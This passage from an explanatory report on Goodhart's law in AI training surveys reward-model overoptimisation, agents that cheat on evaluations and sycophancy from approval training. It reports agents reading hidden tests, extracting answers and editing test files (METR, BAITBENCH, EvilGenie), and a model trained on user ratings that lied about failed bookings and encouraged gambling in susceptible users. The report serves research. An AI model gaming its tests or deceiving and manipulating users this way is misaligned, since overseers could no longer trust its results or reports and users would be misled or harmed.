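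They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

### When the true score keeps rising

HealthBench also marks answers by rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare whole answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model's answers, even over those of a policy trained with the strong judge. The trained policy's answers were more complete but did worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about attributes missing from a proxy. A more accurate judge can't fix the problem, because the rubric itself leaves those qualities out. Whether the true score kept rising in this run therefore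 depends on whether one uses HealthBench or the judges' overall preference as the true score.

In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the policy with the highest proxy reward also had the highest true reward of any policy along the way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score a policy could reach kept rising as they added data.

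It grew slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises that quantity by only 40 per cent. (For the smallest proxy, the logarithm itself fitted almost equally well.) In the theory behind the formula, an optimiser uses a limited number of comparisons to choose among answers whose quality follows a bell curve. Extra searching stops helping once those comparisons can't show which answer is better. This explains why gains level off, but a fall requires a further cause, such as a proxy that gives its highest scores to bad answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that what matters is the proxy's accuracy among the best answers, not its overall accuracy.

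Another way to delay the decline is to collect new labels as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns about the unusual answers the policy has started to produce. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a small policy. The decline tended to shrink each round, especially when they kept all the old labels. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a small decline remained after the fourth under every variant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more favourable result about revising a proxy, but they assumed a person who could see everything the proxy omitted.

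Larger policies didn't make the problem clearly worse in any of these experiments. Gao and colleagues saw almost no difference between their two policy sizes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of undeserved credits rose by about 25 points with the weak judge, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the late scores of three policies of different sizes were 16 to 22 points below their peaks, and the drop showed no consistent relation to size. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

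### Agents that exploit their tests

Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial Goodhart in their results because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the scorer. They warned that more capable models might do so, and that the trends in their results might then no longer hold. Recent tests have found this kind of manipulation by *agents*, which are models that can run code and use other tools.

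METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

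The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed the model wasn't far beyond others of the time, so the highest figure is the least believable.

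Rates of cheating vary widely between benchmarks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking, meaning the agent raised its score without doing the task properly. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) saw two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, openly reward hack when they could edit the test files or write the expected answers into their programs.

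In contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found cheating rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models in 21 games, may explain part of the spread. It found that how often a model cheats in one setting doesn't predict how often it cheats in another. A single percentage therefore can't show how prone a model is to cheating in general.

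The training method may matter more than model size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers made from V3 by reinforcement learning. The survey calls this suggestive evidence for one family of models and does not infer a general effect of scale.

### Which cases are really bugs?

If a model can read its test suite, programmers can fix that bug by hiding the tests properly, and a pass then means again that the program works. A classifier that labels static as a lion fails differently, because it has no single faulty line to correct. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments fall somewhere between these two cases. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

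| Case | Most likely type | Is it a bug in the scorer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: gold score lags behind the proxy from the start | Regressional, perhaps partly causal | No, ordinary error in a learned score |
| Gao and colleagues: gold score falls after its peak | Mainly extremal, by their own account | No, though larger proxies and more data help |
| Karwowski and colleagues: true reward falls along a boundary | Extremal | No, the proxy points in the wrong direction |
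| Unrecognisable images with high class scores | Extremal | No, though robust training helps |
| Yang and colleagues: formulaic answers | Causal at first, then probably extremal | Partly, because many criteria are too generic |
| Mahmoud and colleagues: weak judge | Mixed | Largely, since a stronger judge removes most of it |
| Mahmoud and colleagues: strong judge, incomplete rubric | Extremal, through omitted qualities | No, the rubric leaves out things people care about |
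| METR: the model reads hidden tests or answers | Adversarial | Yes |

METR's cases count as "adversarial" under Gao and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They may not count under Garrabrant's, which requires a second party with its own goals, since a model may cheat just because training rewarded similar behaviour.

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that anyone reporting an exploit say whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. If the model then solves the task, the problem was a bug. If it finds another way to score well without solving the task, fixing loopholes one at a time may not be enough.

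## What happened when AI systems were trained to please people?

Most of these experiments used a model in place of human judges. Companies also train chatbots on the reactions of real users. Of the training methods in use, this is the closest to giving an AI the goal of making people happy.

### What approval measures

A company can collect several signs of approval. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer shortly after reading it, usually before acting on it. A preference vote shows which of two answers someone liked better, though both may have been bad. A return visit may mean that the last conversation helped or that the user finds it hard to stay away.

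*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial, uses separate scales for loneliness, emotional dependence (including distress at being separated from the chatbot) and compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. Someone who did badly on all three might still visit the chatbot several times a day.

Companies confused use with happiness before chatbots. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote Google's 2012 statement that more time spent on YouTube "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says this metric favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube. Thomas and Uminsky add that companies collect such figures on sites designed to be addictive,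 so the figures don't show what people would choose in a healthier setting.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

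OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

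The updated model did more than pay compliments. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was badly suited to finding the problem because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, preference votes and usage, the same kind of approval that had probably helped to cause it.

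The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

These are OpenAI's accounts of its own mistake, and they differ slightly. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The second attributes it to the combination of changes and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither reports an experiment that removed only the new signal, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain.

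### Training on approval alone

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained only on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

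In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, but they couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage habits such as gambling and drinking when users wanted permission. It also learned to leave out the risks when people were unsure about trying something, and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

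In these runs, every user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented ratings shows why. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, the average rating is 7.94 when everyone gets sound advice and 2.14 when everyone gets encouragement. It rises to 8.02 when only the susceptible users get encouragement and the rest get sound advice. A company might not notice a gain of about 1 per cent in its average ratings, but a maximiser would still choose the policy that produces it.

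The model usually had a description of each user, which hinted that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to tell the two groups apart even faster when the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. Another version used identical opening messages, so the model could only tell users apart during the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others. With the invented ratings, encouragement scores higher on average whenever a user is more than 60 per cent likely to be susceptible, so a model that maximises its score will sometimes encourage users who aren't susceptible.

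The harm was also hard to detect and prevent. When 2 per cent of the users in training were susceptible, the trained models did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one.

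When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write down its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its answers.

The users were simulated, and the experimenters decided what the susceptible ones would reward. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that this behaviour can arise, not to estimate how often it would. They found the same pattern in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

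### Do real people reward flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Other forum members had judged every one of these posters at fault, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

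In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher for quality.

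This is good evidence that people can approve of advice that isn't good, but weaker evidence of harm. The experiment measured participants' intentions after a single conversation, not whether anybody apologised. The researchers had also asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may well have been in the right.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. People with a sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, and more understood by the chatbot, than people with a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

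Participants didn't spend less time with others or feel significantly less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The drop was small, and the researchers had preregistered this outcome as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. A company that let users vote would therefore probably pick the sycophantic version, even though it left people a little less satisfied with other people.

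### Are users better or worse off?

Most people don't use chatbots mainly for comfort, so the effect of flattery is only part of the answer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. About 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

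Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small but statistically significant difference. That group also met more people face to face, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being. Everyone knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

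If the loneliness effect is real, it could occur even if all the chatbot's answers were excellent. A user who gets a good answer has reason to click thumbs-up, but that click doesn't record the conversation with a colleague that the answer replaced. The planner similarly took money from something the score left out, but here people made the trade themselves, and nobody knows how much they would mind the loss.

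Evidence on chatbots designed for support or companionship is mixed. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions in which an app called Flourish increased positive feelings and sense of belonging compared with a control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it reviews, texting a chatbot every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen person, though participants had briefly met that person first.

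*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. This link doesn't by itself show that the companions reduce well-being, because people whose lives are getting worse may turn to them more.

### Changing what people like

A system can also raise approval by changing the person who gives it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender includes a simple version of this. In their simulation, the algorithm with the highest measured score served users badly.

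Each item of content is a number, and so is the user's taste, which starts at 0.2. The closer an item is to the user's taste, the more satisfied the user is. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number. But taste gradually moves towards whatever the user has seen. If *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the items so far, taste after *t* items is

(0.2α + *x*₁ + … + *x*ₜ) / (α + *t*)

so the original taste counts for as much as α items of content.

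If α is 5, a recommender that ignores every request and shows the number 0 a hundred times would lower the user's taste from 0.2 to about 0.01. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, satisfaction with each item would rise about 400-fold without any improvement in the recommendations. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine does the same on a larger scale when it makes everybody want only to lie on the ground.

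In the simulation, however, the failure occurs because the designers think α is 50 when it is really 5. After 100 items, they expect a third of the user's taste to be still original, when the true share is less than 5 per cent. The candidate algorithms differ only in how far they move after each request. A first step of 0.19 scores best on the designers' measure, but 0.31 would have served users best.

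Nobody designed these algorithms to change anyone's taste. The result shows only that designers who misjudge such a change can choose badly. It can't show that a change in taste is bad for people, because the true goal in the simulation also counts satisfaction with whatever the user has come to like.

### How close are these cases to the thought experiments?

The GPT-4o episode and the experiments on flattery follow the same pattern as the imagined machines. Although pleasing answers are usually better than annoying ones, training that favours approval can produce answers that people like but that serve them badly. Nobody at OpenAI asked for flattery, just as nobody who asks for happy people wants frozen smiles. The people who received the bad answers also scored them, so high scores did not show that the answers served them well.

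The optimisation pressure was moderate, though. OpenAI mixed approval with other signals, and the resulting chatbot gave some bad answers but came nowhere near the highest-scoring conversation possible. Much of this looks like causal Goodhart, because making advice more supportive doesn't make it better. Williams and colleagues made approval the only signal and got much worse behaviour. This fits the idea that more pressure does more harm, but their simulated users were also designed to reward harmful behaviour. In the studies of real users, the measured effects on well-being were mostly small, and some were positive.

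People also noticed the problem with GPT-4o and could act on it. OpenAI had evidence besides the approval score, including user complaints, its testers' doubts and written guidelines for its models' behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days. The machines in the thought experiments have only the score, and nobody intervenes in time.

OpenAI then changed the objective, but the new one is also a proxy. The company said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, much as Hibbard moved from smiles to life satisfaction in 2005. This should discourage flattery that people come to regret. It would be less effective against a chatbot that users stayed happy with for years while gradually seeing less of their friends.

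## Why not write a more precise criterion?

Most people who hear about frozen smiles or bliss loops suggest adding the conditions that "happy people" left out, so that the goal no longer permits outcomes nobody meant. OpenAI did something similar when it changed its objective after seeing what the old one encouraged.

### Three repairs

Suppose a system maximises the pleasure felt by a fixed list of living people, so creating more people would not raise its score. Its owners look at the highest-scoring plan, add a condition that rules it out, and then look at the plan that now scores highest.

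| Criterion | What the new words exclude | What now scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Happy people | Nothing yet | Everyone on a permanent supply of a euphoric drug |
| … without drugs | Any substance given from outside | Brains altered to produce as much of their own opiates as they can |
| … with free choice | Altering anyone who hasn't agreed | The same alteration, after a campaign so persuasive that everyone agrees |
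| … in contact with reality | People too blissful to notice or understand what is going on | People who understand everything and cannot be saddened by any of it |

A woman in the last of these worlds hears that her son has died. She took no drug, agreed to the operation and understands what has happened, yet she feels as wonderful as she did the day before. Her world is probably better than the first one, so the added conditions did some good. But people's happiness still doesn't depend on how their lives are going, which was much of the problem with the drug. A fourth condition could require that it does, but the system might then score highest by arranging an endless series of easy successes.

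The drug steps come from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which includes many more of them. The programmers subtract 100 points whenever the AI system gives anybody heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it plans research into a new one. When they penalise the system for forcibly drugging people itself, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and later to advertise drugs for voluntary use. A penalty for persuading people to take drugs seems to work, and the system goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish. It then becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it finds that it could make brains produce their own opiates.

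When a new rule forbids a plan, the *nearest unblocked strategy* is the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. A search tends to find it because whatever made the first plan score highly usually makes similar plans score highly too.

Whether the patches eventually work depends on how fast the search widens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 bad plans score higher than the best good one, and that each patch removes 90 per cent of those that remain. If nothing else changes, five patches will probably remove them all. But if the number of plans the system can consider grows twentyfold between patches, the number of bad ones doubles every round. The system may behave well between patches, which is why Yudkowsky expects developers who fix mild early cases to believe, wrongly, that they have learned to handle the problem.

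Arbital gives three preconditions: the system is searching for whatever meets its criterion, the domain is too complicated for anyone to describe every plan similar to a forbidden one, and nobody has given the system an exact definition of what is valuable in that domain. A system maximising happiness would meet all three. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second, because a player who may not use the centre has no other square that works almost the same way. Chess is complicated enough, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its definition of a good position.

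People often treat laws this way. When a government bans a profitable scheme, people very often replace it with a similar one that stays just within the letter of the law. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's computer program, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after the rules changed to block its strategies, Eurisko found a similar one.

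### A wish as long as a morality

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argues that no short list of conditions will be enough. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. You are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button and avoids futures in which anybody presses it, but a burning beam kills you before you can press it. If you had forbidden explosions, she might instead have fallen from an upstairs window and broken her neck.

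How badly this goes depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. Suppose a rescuer has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying her 50 metres, and an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her more than 100 metres. If the pump keeps every future that puts her beyond 100 metres and resets 99 per cent of the others, a rescue is still 1,000 times likelier than the explosion. If it keeps only one in a billion of the others, the explosion is 10,000 times likelier than a rescue. The wish is equally incomplete in both cases, but only in the second is the optimisation pressure strong enough to make a fatal explosion the likely outcome.

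You could try to write the wish out in full. You want your mother alive, unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her family. You would let the family dog die to save her if you had to, but you wouldn't swap another person's life for hers, unless perhaps that person were a convicted murderer. People make these judgements by looking ahead to an outcome, finding that they don't want it, and ruling out whatever leads to it, rather than by consulting a list of rules. A complete wish would therefore have to record their judgement of every possible path.

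Yudkowsky accepts that a person's values have a finite description, but thinks it is long. He concludes that a wish is safe only if the genie shares all your criteria, in which case it is enough to say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for."

In a preface from May 2024, he objects to people citing the essay as a claim that AI systems would be unable to understand or predict human values. The essay is about how complex a system's goal has to be, not about what the system knows.

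The essay gives no estimate of how long the description would be. With the invented figures we used earlier to illustrate Marklund and colleagues' theorem, a safe proxy needed at least half a megabyte. That is far too long for a wish but small for a trained model, so it seems natural to let a system learn the missing conditions from examples.

### What examples leave open

Labelled examples can convey much more than anyone could write down, but many concepts can fit the same labels, as they did with Hibbard's smiles. In *Magical Categories*, his 2008 essay on Hibbard's proposal, Yudkowsky warns against expecting a machine to learn the whole meaning of a short word such as "good" from a few labelled examples.

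He illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest, and it correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back from training. But they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The held-back photographs couldn't reveal this because they had the same difference in weather. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) mentions a real case in which a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was detecting the chest drains doctors use to treat them.

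More varied examples would fix both programs, because people already know what a tank or a collapsed lung is. Yudkowsky's other argument is about cases where people don't yet know the right answer. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive artificially. No number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so people could tell the living from the dead without weighing the considerations that make her case hard.

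Franklin and colleagues make a similar point about the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped, and a police robot using that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. They use the term *model splintering* for cases like this, where features that used to occur together no longer do, and a concept that relied on them no longer applies cleanly. People had to decide which of the features they cared about, because more careful records of old deaths wouldn't have settled the matter. They mostly chose the death of the brain.

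The woman who stays happy when she learns of her son's death is a case of this kind. In almost all the lives we could use as examples, people who fully understood such a loss were sad about it, at least for a while. We therefore can't learn from labels on those lives whether her unbroken happiness is the kind we wanted.

One could also use the patches as examples. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether a system could infer from enough patches that it mustn't imprison small children, even if no patch mentions this. It leaves open whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the person who supplies the patches.

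### Extending a concept to new cases

Franklin and colleagues propose to address splintering through *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to a new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, and his colleagues at the Oxford company Aligned AI made a simple test of its first step.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a collection of face pictures, each with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so the labels could refer to either the faces or the words. The algorithm also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which pair a smiling face with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It has to learn both possible concepts, and a person can then show which one they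 meant by labelling a single conflicting picture.

The test gets harder as conflicting pictures become rarer. Aligned AI reported that its then-unpublished method scored 92.5 per cent when conflicting pictures made up a tenth of the unlabelled set, and averaged about 90 per cent across proportions from zero to 30 per cent. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an algorithm can reach 75 per cent without separating the concepts. For example, if both classifiers read only the word, they are always right about words and right half the time about faces, which averages 75 per cent.

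One commenter thought the task was closer to sorting pictures into four groups than to handling something new. He added that a system prepared for every way a concept might split would need more than two classifiers. "Happy" already has at least five readings in this report.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a method that trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. The researchers tested it on six other sets of images and text, each with two concepts that matched perfectly in the labelled data.

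The results depended heavily on an assumption about how often the two concepts conflict. With an assumed minimum of 10 per cent of cases, the method beat its rivals where the true figure was 10 per cent, but did worse as the true figure rose. With an assumed minimum of 50 per cent, it did best where the true figure was 50 per cent or more, and poorly below that. DivDis, a rival method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), worked best when the concepts conflicted in about half the cases. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification*, a study of DivDis and another earlier method, also finds them highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

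All these methods learn from unlabelled examples of the new situation, and nobody has any from a world of universal bliss. Aligned AI ultimately wanted a method that needs only one such image, perhaps one the system has predicted. Even then, someone has to choose between the candidate concepts. Daniels and colleagues used the correct answers to match each classifier to a concept. At best, a system could show people a case where pleasure and satisfaction conflict and let them say which they meant by "happy".

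### Answers that cannot all be kept

People could answer every such question and still find that their answers don't fit together. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind about ranking populations. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents one with four conditions, which in plain words are:

- *Quality.* Some population whose members all have equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people with lives barely worth living. (This rules out the repugnant conclusion.)
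- *Dominance addition.* Making existing people better off and adding others whose lives are worth living doesn't make a world worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare. For any group at the high level, there is some larger group at the low level such that putting everyone at the middle level would be at least as good as leaving the two groups unequal.
- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.

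No ranking of all possible populations can meet all four conditions, though each sounds reasonable. Huemer's worlds show why, with one extra step. Suppose his world A, with one million people at 100, is the excellent population required by the quality condition. By dominance addition, A+, with those people at 101 and 99 million others at 1, is no worse than A. A world with all 100 million people at 2 has the same total as A+. If 99 million is a large enough group, that world is at least as good as A+ by inequality aversion. By egalitarian dominance, a world with everyone at 3 is better than one with everyone at 2, so it is also better than A. But if lives at 3 are barely worth living, the quality condition implies that A is at least as good as the world at 3.

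A utility function ranks every pair of worlds, so it must break at least one of these conditions, however carefully it is worded. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks everything. Learning the objective from human choices wouldn't avoid the problem, because a learned utility function is still a complete ranking and the people making those choices share the conflicting intuitions.

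He proposes uncertain objectives instead. A system could leave some pairs of worlds unranked, or it could assign probabilities to the possible rankings. In the first case, it would have to leave at least two of the proof's four comparisons open, because any three determine the fourth. In the second, every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more. When no option was clearly better, the system could ask for supervision or choose at random among the well-supported ones.

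Huemer and Tännsjö would give up the quality condition. Eckersley answers that there is so much disagreement that it would be irresponsible at present to build any one answer into a system.

Another reply is that most systems don't decide who will exist. The proof requires adding people, so this seems a good answer for a system that schedules buses. It is less convincing for one that allocates medical care, which, as Eckersley points out, affects people's fertility as well as the length and quality of their lives. Even there, the theorem doesn't show how much harm a violation would do, and a formula that fails only when comparing enormous populations might work well in a hospital.

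The harder question for Eckersley is what an uncertain system should do. If it weights the rival theories by probability and picks the option with the highest average, it has a complete ranking again. It can avoid this by asking people or choosing at random, but he admits that such a system will still sometimes violate the conditions. He thinks this is better because the violations won't systematically favour one objective over the others. He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be much less likely to disempower people.

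### Principles read with judgement

People rarely give each other a complete criterion, though everything so far assumes that somebody has to supply one. An employer can ask a carer to keep an elderly client happy without having to rule out giving the client heroin.

In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that "maximise this, except for that" looks hopeless. He therefore expects sensible developers not to build systems that work this way. If nobody can define what we want to maximise, he argues, we need a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined. Yudkowsky suspects that advanced systems, including the designs Christiano favours, will still take the maximum of something over a huge range of options.

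Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is written in ordinary prose and mostly aims to cultivate good judgement, alongside a short list of absolute prohibitions. One reason it gives is that narrow rules can generalise badly. For example, if Anthropic trained a model always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, the model might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs.

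Under the constitution, Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. It may offer emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it, and it should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages behaviour that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

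Neither document turns well-being into a score, and Anthropic says it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense. A reader with good sense who relied on these meanings would reject every outcome in the table of repairs, including ones the writers had never thought of. Arrhenius's theorem also has less force against this approach, since a model can help someone through a bad week without ranking all possible populations.

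But the information missing from the text has to come from the interpreter. This is Yudkowsky's safe genie again, which needs hardly any instructions because it already shares your criteria. Two models could learn from the same constitution and read it differently, so testers have to examine each model as well as the text. If developers train a model by having another model score how well its answers follow the principles, that score is a proxy too, and it can fail in the same way as the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. (Whether a model that reads the principles correctly will also act on them is a separate question.)

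The interpreter also has to make new moral judgements in new cases. For example, Anthropic's constitution treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. That seems a sensible test for someone who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. But an interpreter must also decide who may influence that reflection. If the influence can include the most persuasive campaign a system can devise, the brain operation that everyone in the table agreed to would also pass the test.

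## Would a system that understood what we meant still do this?

Anyone with good sense knows that "keep people happy" doesn't mean putting everyone on a drip. A machine able to build and run those drips for the whole human race would presumably know this too. Some critics conclude that the thought experiments make no sense, because they need a machine that excels at everything except understanding its instructions.

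### Too clever to make the mistake

Hibbard's plan to teach machines from human smiles began the argument about molecular smiley faces. In 2006 he objected that Yudkowsky's machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

This objection works against a machine that confuses the two, but a machine can tell them apart and still give them the same score. An examiner told to mark essays purely by length can easily recognise ten pages of nonsense, but must still give them a higher mark than five good pages.

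Intelligence alone also does not settle what counts as a smile. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint, so the answer depends on why they are sorting.

### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, agrees with Hibbard and goes further, claiming that these scenarios are logically incoherent. He argues that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed rewiring everyone's brains so that they were happiest sitting in jars, yet MIRI's writers call a machine with the same plan superintelligent.

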